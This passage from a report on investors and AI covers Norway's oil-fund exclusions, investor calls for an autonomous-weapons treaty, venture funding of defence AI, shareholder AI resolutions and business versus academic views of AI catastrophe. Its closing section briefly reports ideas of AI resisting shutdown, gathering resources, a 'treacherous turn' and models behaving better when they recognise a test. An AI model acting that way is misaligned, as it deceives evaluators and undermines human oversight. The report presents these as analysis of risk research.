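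In November 2025 the government suspended the rules, partly because they might have forced the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. This matters for military AI because the big technology companies are both important suppliers of it and a large part of any global portfolio. A small fund can sell them and accept returns that differ somewhat from the market's, but selling is much more expensive for a fund whose task is to hold the whole market.

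Under the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the Council on Ethics still identifies companies that break the criteria, but it reports them to Norges Bank so that the bank can consider using its influence as a shareholder. The council can recommend lifting existing exclusions but not imposing new ones. The guidelines name eight kinds of weapon, including blinding lasers but not autonomous weapons.

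A commission led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, published its proposals for permanent rules on 15 October 2026. It recommended letting the fund invest in makers of nuclear weapons based in Britain, France and the United States, Norway's nuclear-armed allies. Fouche and Wagner (2026), in *Norwegen erwägt Ende des Investment-Banns für Rüstungskonzerne*, estimate that the fund could then invest tens of billions of dollars in companies such as Airbus, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The commission would also let the central bank decide whether to publish its reasons for selling its shares in a company. Gjedrem said the fund's size had made it more visible abroad and therefore more vulnerable. The United States had criticised it for selling its shares in Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machines.

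The Church of Norway raised autonomous weapons in a letter to the commission, pointing to Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza. But tportal's *Norveška ruši pravilo* mentions only biological and chemical weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as staying on the forbidden list. The commission would also drop the duty to check whether states use a company's weapons lawfully, according to Income Magazine's *Fondul suveran al Norvegiei, de 2.300 de miliarde de dolari*. If parliament agrees, the fund will lose the rule that could most easily have covered autonomous weapons without having to define them. The government will present its own proposals in spring 2027, and parliament should vote in the middle of the year. The existing exclusions remain in place until then.

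### Investors ask for a treaty

Some investors have asked governments to create the norm on autonomous weapons that is currently missing. In September 2025, Etica Funds and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots launched a statement calling for negotiations on a treaty that would ensure human control over the use of force and prohibit machines that target people. By 27 October, 21 institutions with combined assets of more than $157 billion had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Investor Statement on Autonomous Weapons launched at ICCR Conference in New York*. By the beginning of 2026, Etica Funds counted 41 institutions with more than $247 billion.

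The totals make the support look broader than it is. The Norwegian asset manager Storebrand, one of the first 21 signatories, manages well over $100 billion, so it probably accounts for most of the original total. Several other signatories belong to the same groups, such as Banca Etica and its fund company. All 41 together manage about a ninth as much as Norway's oil fund. Some also had no shares in arms makers to sell. The Dutch signatory Triodos Bank, for example, already excludes every kind of weapon, so arms makers have little reason to fear losing it as a shareholder.

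Triodos says it still wants a treaty because civilian and military products share so many parts that even an investor who avoids all weapons can't rule out financing an autonomous one. A bank might lend to a maker of farm robots and later find the robots' navigation system in an attack drone. A treaty would give investors a common standard and a stronger basis for demanding information from companies.

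How much a treaty would help investors depends on its terms. Stop Killer Robots and Etica Funds' *Support the Investor Statement on Regulating Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes one that would ban autonomous weapons that people can't meaningfully control and those that target humans, and regulate the rest.

This would be an improvement for armies and diplomats, but investors would still struggle to turn it into a list of companies to exclude. The same drone could be legal under human control if its software recognised only tanks, but would be illegal if its software recognised people. A fund would have to know which software each customer had, or exclude every company that makes the drone. By comparison, the cluster-munitions treaty lets LPPI exclude a company for the product alone. The November 2026 review conference in Geneva gave diplomats two more years to work on an instrument, so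 investors won't have even this limited help soon.

### The return to defence since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine changed many investors' minds about weapons in general. European governments wanted to rearm, and some savers came to see arms companies as protection against an attack. Profits also made defence shares more attractive. According to Morningstar figures reported by IPE in 2026, global defence shares returned 320% over ten years, compared with 198% for global shares as a whole. European defence shares had risen by about 250% since early 2022.

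The Danish pension fund PFA dropped its exclusion of large European arms companies in 2022. Its defence investments returned 371% over the next 34 months, compared with 38% for a broad world index. The timing was unusually good, and PFA didn't expect such gains to continue. Sweden's KPA Pension, which had avoided the whole arms industry since the 1990s, also ended its ban after about two years of discussion, though it still excludes controversial weapons.

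A diversified fund loses less by excluding defence shares than these figures suggest. Over the ten years, defence shares returned about 15.4% a year and all shares about 11.5%. A fund that would have held 1% of its shares in defence gave up roughly 0.04 percentage points a year by excluding it. Norway's fund reports the same annual loss from all its product-based exclusions over a longer period, mostly from excluding weapons makers, which adds up to 3.51 percentage points of cumulative return. On a fund of that size, even 0.04 points is worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A trustee could reasonably consider this a lot of money, or a small amount to give up for a principle.

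The Church of England's pension fund lowered its limit for defence revenue from 10% to 5%, while the church's endowment replaced its 10% limit with a closer review of what a company sells and to whom. Dan Neale, who works on the endowment's policy, told IPE that the old rule allowed a conglomerate with 9% of its sales in missiles but excluded a clothing company with 12% in army uniforms. In March 2026 the pension fund of Waltham Forest, a London borough, decided to stop investing in defence altogether after advisers found that this would do no significant financial harm.

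In June 2025 the European Commission also moved to narrow the category by replacing the vague term "controversial weapons" in the EU's rules for climate benchmarks with "prohibited weapons", which it listed as anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, biological weapons and chemical weapons. The Commission wanted to reassure investors that they could call a fund sustainable and still finance most of the arms industry. Under this definition, a sustainable fund may hold companies that make nuclear or autonomous weapons, though it can still choose to exclude them.

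Some investors now care less about the type of weapon than about who will own it. Denmark's AkademikerPension recently readmitted nine companies with links to nuclear weapons in Europe, then excluded four others over possible roles in American and Chinese nuclear programmes. The Norwegian commission would readmit companies that make warheads for Norway's allies, and LPPI already accepts companies that make them for the five recognised nuclear powers. If investors agree to exclude autonomous weapons, they may well make the same exception for companies that supply their own countries' armies and those of allies.

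Ordinary arms companies are also moving into autonomous systems, so investors who return to defence may finance these systems without choosing to. Norway's fund, for example, owns 2.3% of Germany's Rheinmetall, which agreed in 2025 to work with Anduril on European versions of Anduril's drones.

### Venture money and pension savings

Many of the companies most committed to autonomy are private, so exclusion lists for listed shares don't cover them. They raise money in large rounds from venture investors. In June 2025 Anduril raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, with $1 billion coming from Founders Fund, the venture firm Peter Thiel co-founded. The same month Helsing raised €600 million in a round led by the investment company of Spotify co-founder Daniel Ek. Several bands protested by removing their music from Spotify, which was otherwise unrelated to Helsing.

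Venture firms mostly invest other people's money, and usually contribute less than 5% of a fund themselves. A pension fund that invests in a venture fund becomes a "limited partner", which provides capital, while the venture firm, or "general partner", chooses the companies. A teachers' pension fund can therefore end up invested in a weapons company that its trustees have never discussed.

For the Business and Human Rights Centre's *Saving for the future or threatening the future* (2026), the research group Empower looked for pension funds among the investors in 32 companies it had selected. These companies' generative AI systems were being developed, marketed or positioned for current or future military use, either by the companies themselves or by others. Empower found at least 182 pension funds, 79 public and 103 private.

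The figure is the number of pension funds and doesn't show how much money they have in military technology. Suppose one pension fund puts €100 million into a €2 billion venture fund, which spends €40 million on an AI company that makes 2% of its sales to armed forces. The pension fund's share of that stake is €2 million, of which only about €40,000 corresponds to military business. Another pension fund puts €100 million into a venture fund that invests only in drone makers. Each pension fund adds one to the total, although the second has 2,500 times as much money in military technology.

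The choice of companies further inflates the figure. The 32 include OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but most of what they sell has nothing to do with war. Anthropic is included although it lost Pentagon business by refusing to let its models run fully autonomous weapons. The study also counts surveillance and planning as "military use", so it can't show how many pension funds finance weapons that choose their own targets. A pension fund may also have committed its money years before a company took military work, since limited partners typically lock in their money for a decade without knowing what the venture firm will invest in.

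The study is more convincing as evidence that pension funds don't know what they own. Venture funds disclose little, so more than 182 pension funds may well be exposed. The usual remedies are also weak in private markets, where an investor can't file a shareholder resolution and may not be able to sell for years. The Business and Human Rights Centre wants pension funds to negotiate before they commit any money. They could demand reports on military uses, or name forbidden investments in a side letter, a separate agreement that gives one investor special terms. LPPI already requires its outside managers to accept its controversial-weapons screen in this way. A side letter about autonomous weapons is practical because only the two parties need to agree on a definition.

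The Centre goes too far when it says that fiduciary duty and responsible investment never conflict. A trustee who stayed out of defence after 2022 gave up returns for members, even if a diversified fund gave up only a little. The Centre is more convincing when it argues that a venture firm's refusal to disclose military risks is itself a warning sign, because a trustee can't judge an investment without knowing what it is.

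### Whether exclusion changes a company

An exclusion might work by making capital more expensive for the excluded company. If some investors refuse to hold its shares, others have to hold more than they would like, and they want a higher return for the extra risk. The company then has to earn more on each new factory to satisfy its shareholders, so it may build fewer.

Excluding arms companies usually raises the return they must offer investors only slightly, as a simple version of the standard theory shows. Suppose arms companies make up 1% of the world's shares and investors with a fifth of all the money exclude them. Everyone else must then hold 1.25% of their money in arms companies, a quarter of a percentage point more than before. The extra return they need is this increase multiplied by their risk aversion and by the variance of the part of arms shares' returns that doesn't follow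 the market. With risk aversion of 3 and a standard deviation of 20%, the extra return is 3 × 0.2² × 0.0025, or 0.03 percentage points a year, which is too small to make any company cancel a factory. If investors with four-fifths of the money excluded arms companies, it would be about 0.5 points, which might begin to affect such decisions.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculate in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that divestment changes the cost of capital too little to affect companies' decisions. They also found no detectable effect when companies entered or left a leading American index of socially responsible shares. The best-known contrary evidence is *The Price of Sin* (2009), in which Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that American alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares had returned around 3% a year more than comparable ones. This is consistent with exclusion having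 kept their prices low. But fear of lawsuits could also have kept tobacco shares cheap, and David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi later showed that these companies' high profitability and cautious investment could explain the extra return.

The high returns on defence shares since 2022 don't settle the matter either, because they came mainly from a war and a wave of orders that few investors had expected, not from a discount that investors had created by excluding them.

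Evidence on whether exclusion changes companies' conduct is more mixed. The Council on Ethics' *The Council's activities, 2015–2025* reports that between 2015 and 2025 Norges Bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice and lifted 20 exclusions. An exclusion can end because the company has reformed, but also because it has sold a division or finished a project. The 2020 committee saw reason to believe that the council's work influenced companies, though it regarded this as a side effect. The rules were meant to keep Norway from taking part in serious wrongs, which they could do even if no company changed.

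South Korea's Hanwha group shows how a company can satisfy investors by transferring a weapons business rather than closing it. Norway's fund excluded Hanwha for years because it made cluster munitions. In 2020 Hanwha moved that business into a separate company, Korea Defense Industry, which is now on LPPI's list. The American company Textron did stop making cluster munitions in 2016, but it blamed the difficulty of getting government approval for foreign sales. By then a treaty and years of campaigning had made such sales politically awkward. Investors' exclusions may have contributed to that stigma, as PAX hopes they do, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the treaty and the campaigning.

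Investors who refuse to fund young makers of autonomous weapons can hurt them more than they could hurt Textron, because these companies, like frontier AI companies, still need to raise money. But a refusal hurts only if no other investor steps in, and Anduril and Helsing easily found investors in June 2025.

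## Shareholder resolutions and engagement with companies

Investors who keep their shares can try to change what a company does. They can write to and meet its managers, which the industry calls engagement, or put a resolution to a shareholder vote. AI resolutions at the largest American technology companies have all failed, but boards sometimes change a policy without losing a vote.

### From a proposal to a vote

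SEC Rule 14a-8 lets small shareholders put a proposal on the ballot at a company's annual meeting without paying to contact the other shareholders. A shareholder qualifies by holding $2,000 of shares for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one, and gets 500 words to make the case. The company prints the proposal in the proxy statement it sends out before the vote, usually next to the board's reasons for opposing it.

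To exclude a proposal, a company needs a reason the rule allows, such as that the subject is ordinary business. It must notify the SEC at least 80 days before filing its proxy statement. Companies traditionally also asked for a "no-action letter", in which SEC staff gave their view on whether the company could exclude the proposal. Ballotpedia (2026) explains that these letters were not legally binding, but they settled most disputes.

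Large investors own shares in thousands of companies, so many rely on proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis, which study each ballot and recommend how to vote. Even a majority vote is usually only advisory, because state law leaves the running of a company to its directors. The company may exclude a repeated proposal if it won less than 5% of the last vote after one attempt, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more.

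### A rule without a referee

In November 2025, SEC staff stopped giving their view on most exclusions of shareholder proposals, citing a backlog from the government shutdown, according to Mondaq's *SEC Will Not Weigh In On Exclusion Of Most Shareholder Proposals*. Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) reports that they stopped answering requests altogether in August 2026. Companies now decide for themselves whether to exclude a proposal, and a proponent who disagrees has to sue or campaign against the directors.

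The change seems to have mattered at Amazon. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports that Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, four of which still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8. It argues mainly that Congress never authorised it to regulate a matter that belongs to state law. It also argues that shareholder proposals take up a lot of management time and rarely pass, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026). The comment period ended on 20 November. BCLP's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) says adoption is likely and lawsuits may follow.

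Without the rule, shareholders would mostly have to follow each company's bylaws and pay to contact other investors themselves. A second change would make it easier for managers to vote on a proposal on behalf of shareholders whose returned proxy cards didn't list it, unless those shareholders had ticked a box to refuse. Someone with $2,000 of shares could hardly compete with managers for votes under these conditions. Microsoft has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 regardless of these changes (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

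### What shareholders have asked about AI

In an early case, Amazon shareholders voted in 2019 on two proposals about the company's facial-recognition software. A proposal to stop selling it to governments unless the board found that it didn't contribute to rights violations won 2.4% of the vote, while a request for an independent study won about 27%. Most later proponents have asked for reports, which are easier for a cautious fund to support.

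| Company and year | Request | Lead proponent | Board's reply | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2025 | A report on whether its checks stop customers, such as armed forces, from misusing its AI and cloud services | Catholic sisters and other investors | Opposed | Over 26% |
| Palantir, 2026 | An independent report on whether customers' use of its defence products contributes to violations of the laws of war | Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) | Opposed | 8.3% |
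| Palantir, 2026 | A human rights assessment of all its products | Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace | It would reveal nothing "materially useful", and contracts are confidential | 12.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal oversight of AI by the board's audit committee | The United Church of Canada's pension plan | The board has the expertise and a new risk committee | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on AI-generated misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | Its AI principles already reduce the risk | 9.3% |
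| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on the data used to train AI | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | Existing oversight is enough | 12.2% |

Boards usually answer that existing policies cover the subject, and rarely deny that it matters. For example, when shareholders asked Meta for a report on AI misinformation in 2024, the company pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI", according to Fortune (2024).

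The proposal about Palantir's defence products comes closest to addressing autonomous weapons. It cites Project Maven and American drone strikes but doesn't mention weapons that choose their own targets (PRI, *Customer Use of Products Contributing to Human Rights Harms at Palantir Technologies*). At Alphabet, an earlier request for a report on customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship and military purposes won only 4.5% of the vote (PRI, *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas*).

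Support has fallen as the number of proposals has grown. AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 21.4% support in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. The most popular one in 2026, which won 18.4% at Amazon, was about whether data centres would keep the company from meeting its climate targets. The request about training data at Meta won 10.2%.

No resolution that reached a ballot appears to have named loss of control or superintelligence. *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) lists topics from a review by ISS, which include weapons development but neither of these subjects. Glass Lewis doesn't mention either in its account of the 2026 votes. A company may have excluded such a proposal from its ballot. The nearest equivalent is the request for AI oversight at Alphabet, whose text, in PRI's *Formal Oversight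 of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, warns of "new unforeseen risks to the human rights of billions of users".

One reason is probably that the churches, unions, pension funds and conservative groups that file resolutions mostly extend their existing campaigns to AI. Another is that the companies that have warned most explicitly about extinction have been private. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 can't qualify to file under Rule 14a-8 until November 2027, if the rule still exists, and would then face founders who control most of the votes.

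### How 96% can lose

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares carry one vote and Class C shares none. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares but 58.9% of the votes. In June 2026 shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) assumes that all 8.358 billion Class B votes went against the proposal and subtracts them from the votes against.

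| | For | Against | Abstained | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 3,847 million | 8,503 million | 20 million | 31% |
| Without Class B | 3,847 million | 145 million | 20 million | 96% |

By this estimate, nearly all the outside votes supported the proposal, but it still lost by more than two to one. Other shareholders could not end the founders' control without the founders' consent.

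The three AI proposals would have failed even without the founders' Class B votes. By the same method, support among outside shareholders was about 38% for the report on training data, 29% for the one on misinformation and 12% for AI oversight by the audit committee.

Campaigners can also overcorrect for founders' voting power. At Palantir, a special class of shares tops up the three founders' votes to 49.999999% of the total, according to Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026). Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace Urge Palantir to Conduct Human Rights* (2026) announced that 56% of "non-insider" shareholders had backed the human rights assessment. But the group had subtracted the founders' unexercised share options, which carry no votes. If the founders cast half the votes, all against, then the 12.5% in favour was about a quarter of the remaining votes. That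 is close to the result at Microsoft, where no founder has extra votes, and is respectable for a critical resolution, though far from a majority.

### What large investors say and how they vote

Many investors say they want boards to take AI seriously. Mishra reports that a coalition for ethical AI represented more than $8.5 trillion in assets in February 2024, which is less than BlackRock manages alone. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, said it expected boards to be accountable for AI, companies to be open about how they use it, and managers to have a robust process for handling its risks. The large American index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have generally asked boards to oversee AI where it is material to the business and left the method to directors.

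Norway's fund has voted broadly in line with its stated positions. In 2024, it and the British manager Legal & General planned to support a union proposal that Apple disclose its use of AI and any ethical guidelines, according to *Major Shareholders Planning to Force Apple to Reveal Use of AI* (2024). The proposal won about 37% of the vote, an unusually high share. Both investors also supported the human rights assessment at Palantir. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Vår stemmegivning*, the Norwegian fund publishes its votes five days before each meeting, so other investors can take them into account. But its stake in each company is small, and its support wasn't enough to pass any of the AI proposals at Meta in May 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026).

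The index managers have far more votes but seldom use them to support shareholder proposals. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites a report by the campaign group Majority Action, which found that BlackRock and Vanguard opposed all or nearly all such proposals in 2025. A board can therefore ignore what these managers ask of it without much fear of losing a vote. Their voting doesn't strictly contradict those requests, since a fund can want good oversight and still think a particular report would be useless.

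Large funds also have legal reasons to be careful. Investors with more than 5% of a company can file a short ownership report if they aren't trying to influence control of it. Mayer Brown's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) explains that the SEC's revised guidance of February 2025 made it less clear whether a large fund that presses managers for changes can still file the short report. The guidance therefore discourages private pressure as well as public votes. A political backlash in the United States has also made support for environmental and social proposals less attractive, according to Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026).

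### Whether companies change

Supporters say a proposal can influence a company without passing. One told Global Sisters Report that board members pay attention even to low votes, and that boards had often acted on resolutions that never won a majority. Some of this influence doesn't appear in voting records, because proponents withdraw a proposal once the company offers a concession. After talks with Power Corporation, the Canadian investor group MÉDAC withdrew a proposal asking the company to sign a government code on AI, according to BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026).

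The public successes are hard to credit to shareholders. Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to American police in June 2020, a year after the first votes but also during nationwide protests over the killing of George Floyd. Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025 after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in its cloud. Employees and investors had been pressing Microsoft about Gaza, but an earlier review by the company had found no misuse, and it looked again only after the press reports. Investors were still dissatisfied a year later. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes Microsoft's published summary for not explaining whether the data helped the army choose targets. Shareholders will vote on the subject again on 8 December 2026, and the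 board opposes the proposal.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal on AI oversight with one success, the creation of Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee before the vote, but the dates don't support this. In the proposal, its proponents complain that changes to the committee's charter in October 2025 removed oversight of civil and human rights, so they were reacting to the reorganisation.

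Other companies refused investors' requests. In *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*, New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds with about $311 billion, asked the company for an independent assessment of its work for the immigration authorities. In May 2026, 34 investors with $336 billion in assets also wrote to Palantir's board. The board still opposed the sisters' proposal. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, sold its Palantir shares instead. Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 despite years of questions from investors about military customers.

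### Investors' politics and directors' judgment

SEC chairman Paul Atkins has urged companies not to let proposals be "weaponized by those who represent fringe interests". He pointed out that one person had filed about 41% of the proposals voted on in the 2025–26 season but won a majority on only 8% of them, which he called the "tyranny of the minority", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*. Shopify's board made a similar complaint about a request for a responsible AI policy, calling it "a solution in search of a problem" and saying the proponent was sending the same template to very different companies.

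This argument has some merit. Global Sisters Report says that Catholic sisters usually buy only the minimum number of shares they need to file a resolution, so they have almost no money at stake if they are wrong. Directors also know far more about a company's products than a church pension fund does.

A minority of shareholders can't impose its will on a company through advisory votes that it loses. The prolific filer's 8% success rate was about the same as the 7% for all proposals in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Suspicion of Shareholder Proposals Hurts Corporate Democracy* argues that institutional investors now use proposals as a cheap way to tell directors what they think without campaigning to replace them. Shareholders also don't seem to vote simply on the proponent's politics. At Alphabet in 2026, conservative groups filed the AI proposal that won the most support, which was about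 training data, as well as two others that won about 0.2% each.

The objection is strongest when shareholders try to make a technical decision, such as when a model is safe to release. It is much weaker when they ask for information that only the company has, as most AI resolutions do. Directors may reasonably refuse to publish military secrets or details that would help attackers, but they could still let an independent assessor review this material and publish the conclusions.

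## How business assessments relate to academic debate

No AI resolution that reached a shareholder vote appears to have named loss of control, although philosophers and computer scientists have written about it for decades. Companies have borrowed some terms and tests from this literature, and technology investors have paid for part of the research. But businesses and scholars use different standards to decide what counts as a danger.

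### Harm, time, probability and evidence

Businesses mostly count harm to their own finances, while scholars count harm to everyone but disagree about which harms are existential. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) suggest reserving "existential" for extinction, because both sides of the debate use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably. The philosopher Toby Ord also includes a dystopia from which humanity can never recover. If an AI company sold surveillance software to a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could then overthrow, the result would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, but the company would gain a lasting source of revenue.

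Businesses also give less weight to harm further in the future. A company that wants an 8% yearly return would pay at most about €730 million today to prevent a €10 billion loss in 2060. Longtermist philosophers, who think effects on the far future should dominate decisions today, generally don't discount future lives, so they consider 1,000 deaths in 2060 as bad as 1,000 deaths this year.

Companies tend to stop discussing a threat once it seems unlikely enough. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the cut-off should be lower for worse outcomes. Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that threatens the whole human species,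 Price offers the safety record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit for the cut-off.

Businesses already accept this principle for losses they could survive. It underlies the legal test of materiality, and European Union rules require insurers to hold enough capital to cover losses expected once in 200 years. But once a disaster is large enough to destroy the company, a larger one costs shareholders nothing extra, so the principle no longer affects the company's calculation.

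Some academics reject the principle too, at least for extinction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero would make it outrank every other problem. They point out that governments spend little on preventing asteroid strikes, which could also wipe people out. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The asteroid example also suggests a compromise, because NASA tracks large asteroids and tested a way to deflect one in 2022 without making this a top priority.

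Businesses and academics also accept different evidence. Underwriters want a record of losses. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, no AI could do much of either, so no insurer could have set a premium from his argument. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that surveys of experts collect personal judgements, which people then treat like the measured odds of a coin toss. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch.

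### What business took from Bostrom and others

Bostrom's book reached technology executives unusually quickly. Musk recommended it on Twitter within weeks. In February 2015 Altman praised it in a blog post where he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By the end of that year he and Musk had helped found OpenAI. The book therefore helped to inspire one of the main competitors in the race to superintelligence, whose dangers it had described.

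The capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous, is probably the most useful thing companies took from this literature. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Bostrom had predicted similar behaviours on theoretical grounds. The testing team later became METR, one of the groups whose results might set the price of a catastrophe bond.

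Companies were slower to adopt Bostrom's warning about safety tests. He described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak but changes once it is strong enough to win. If that can happen, passing a test does not prove that an AI is safe. Anthropic made a milder version of this point when it told investors that its models may behave better when they recognise a test.

The term "alignment" changed meaning when businesses adopted it. Scholars used it for the problem of giving a very powerful system goals that are good for people. In 2022 OpenAI used it for training a language model to follow instructions, which also improves the product. A company can make progress on that training without having an answer to the original problem. "P(doom)", an estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, has become common in interviews, but Anthropic gave no such figure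 in its prospectus.

Businesses mostly dropped the parts of the academic debate that would cost them money. Bostrom suggested that companies promise to share with all of humanity any profits above an enormous sum, such as a trillion dollars a year. OpenAI came closest to this among major AI companies by capping investors' returns, but it abolished the cap in 2025. Corporate risk registers also have no equivalent of the weight Bostrom gives to future generations.

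### Who pays for the research

People who made fortunes in technology have funded research on AI catastrophe almost from the start. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research in 2015. The largest donor has been Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Loi and colleagues, citing a 2023 post on the discussion site LessWrong, report that it had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also mention a British government programme partly funded by industry and venture investors, and OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman AI.

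Company scientists have written some of the field's main papers. Amodei was at Google when he and Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned worries about future AI into problems that researchers could study in existing systems. Companies' role in AI research generally has also grown. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *Science* in 2023 that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had an industry co-author, up from 22% in 2000.

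Both sides of the debate have these ties. One of Richards's co-authors is a vice president at Google, and one of Swoboda's co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and isn't worried about extinction, runs an AI company worth about $3 billion. Anyone who discounts arguments because of who pays for them would also have to discount the arguments of many sceptics.

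It is much harder to show that the money changed what scholars study. Loi and colleagues point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the donor had access, but not that the access changed what the senator did.

The evidence is better for research that companies do themselves. In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that private-sector researchers concentrated on data-hungry deep learning at the expense of other methods and of work on AI's social and ethical effects. But this finding doesn't show how grants affect university researchers, who may have applied for them because the subject already interested them. The field as a whole clearly hasn't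 adopted the funders' concerns, since very few of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed named existential risk as their main worry.

### Whether talk of doom is marketing

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, communication professor Serazio (2026) makes the most careful version of the argument that extinction warnings are marketing. Serazio accepts that the danger may be real and the warnings sincere, but argues that AI companies need enormous investment, which investors will provide only for an extraordinarily powerful technology. A warning that AI could end civilisation suggests to investors that it is that powerful, whether or not the speaker means to sell anything. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) goes further, arguing that insiders who issue such warnings really mean that their own work is supremely important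 and deserves unprecedented funding.

The timing gives this some support. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls that in 2019 OpenAI called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, then released it without any disaster. In April 2026, while preparing to list its shares, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few vetted organisations. The article also cites research going back to the 1940s that found admitting a weakness can make a speaker more persuasive. But Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos. The model had also found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems, so there was more evidence for the warning about it than for the one about GPT-2.

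Warnings can also bring a regulatory advantage. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, called the September 2026 push for a slowdown "self-serving". In Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*, he argues that a slower pace would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from Chinese and open-source competitors. Musk also appears to have had mixed motives when he signed an open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, the same month he incorporated xAI.

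*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) calls all these stories "clearly false". The best evidence is that some of the warnings are older than OpenAI and Anthropic. Amodei took part in a long discussion about the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped AI organisations would cooperate. He made a similar proposal in 2026.

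Other people have lost money, or risked losing it, by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off the September debate, probably gave up millions. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the prize with Hinton and LeCun, had never worked for a major AI company when he became an activist.

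Many executives whose companies sell AI have played down its dangers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI appearing. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped, and Huang and Zuckerberg have been similarly dismissive. These statements are weaker evidence than they seem against the view that warnings about AI are marketing, because large companies with established products have less need than start-ups to impress investors. Altman's record is harder to explain as marketing. He warned of extinction in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, but didn't mention extinction in a long essay about AI's future in September 2024, shortly before OpenAI raised $6.6 billion.

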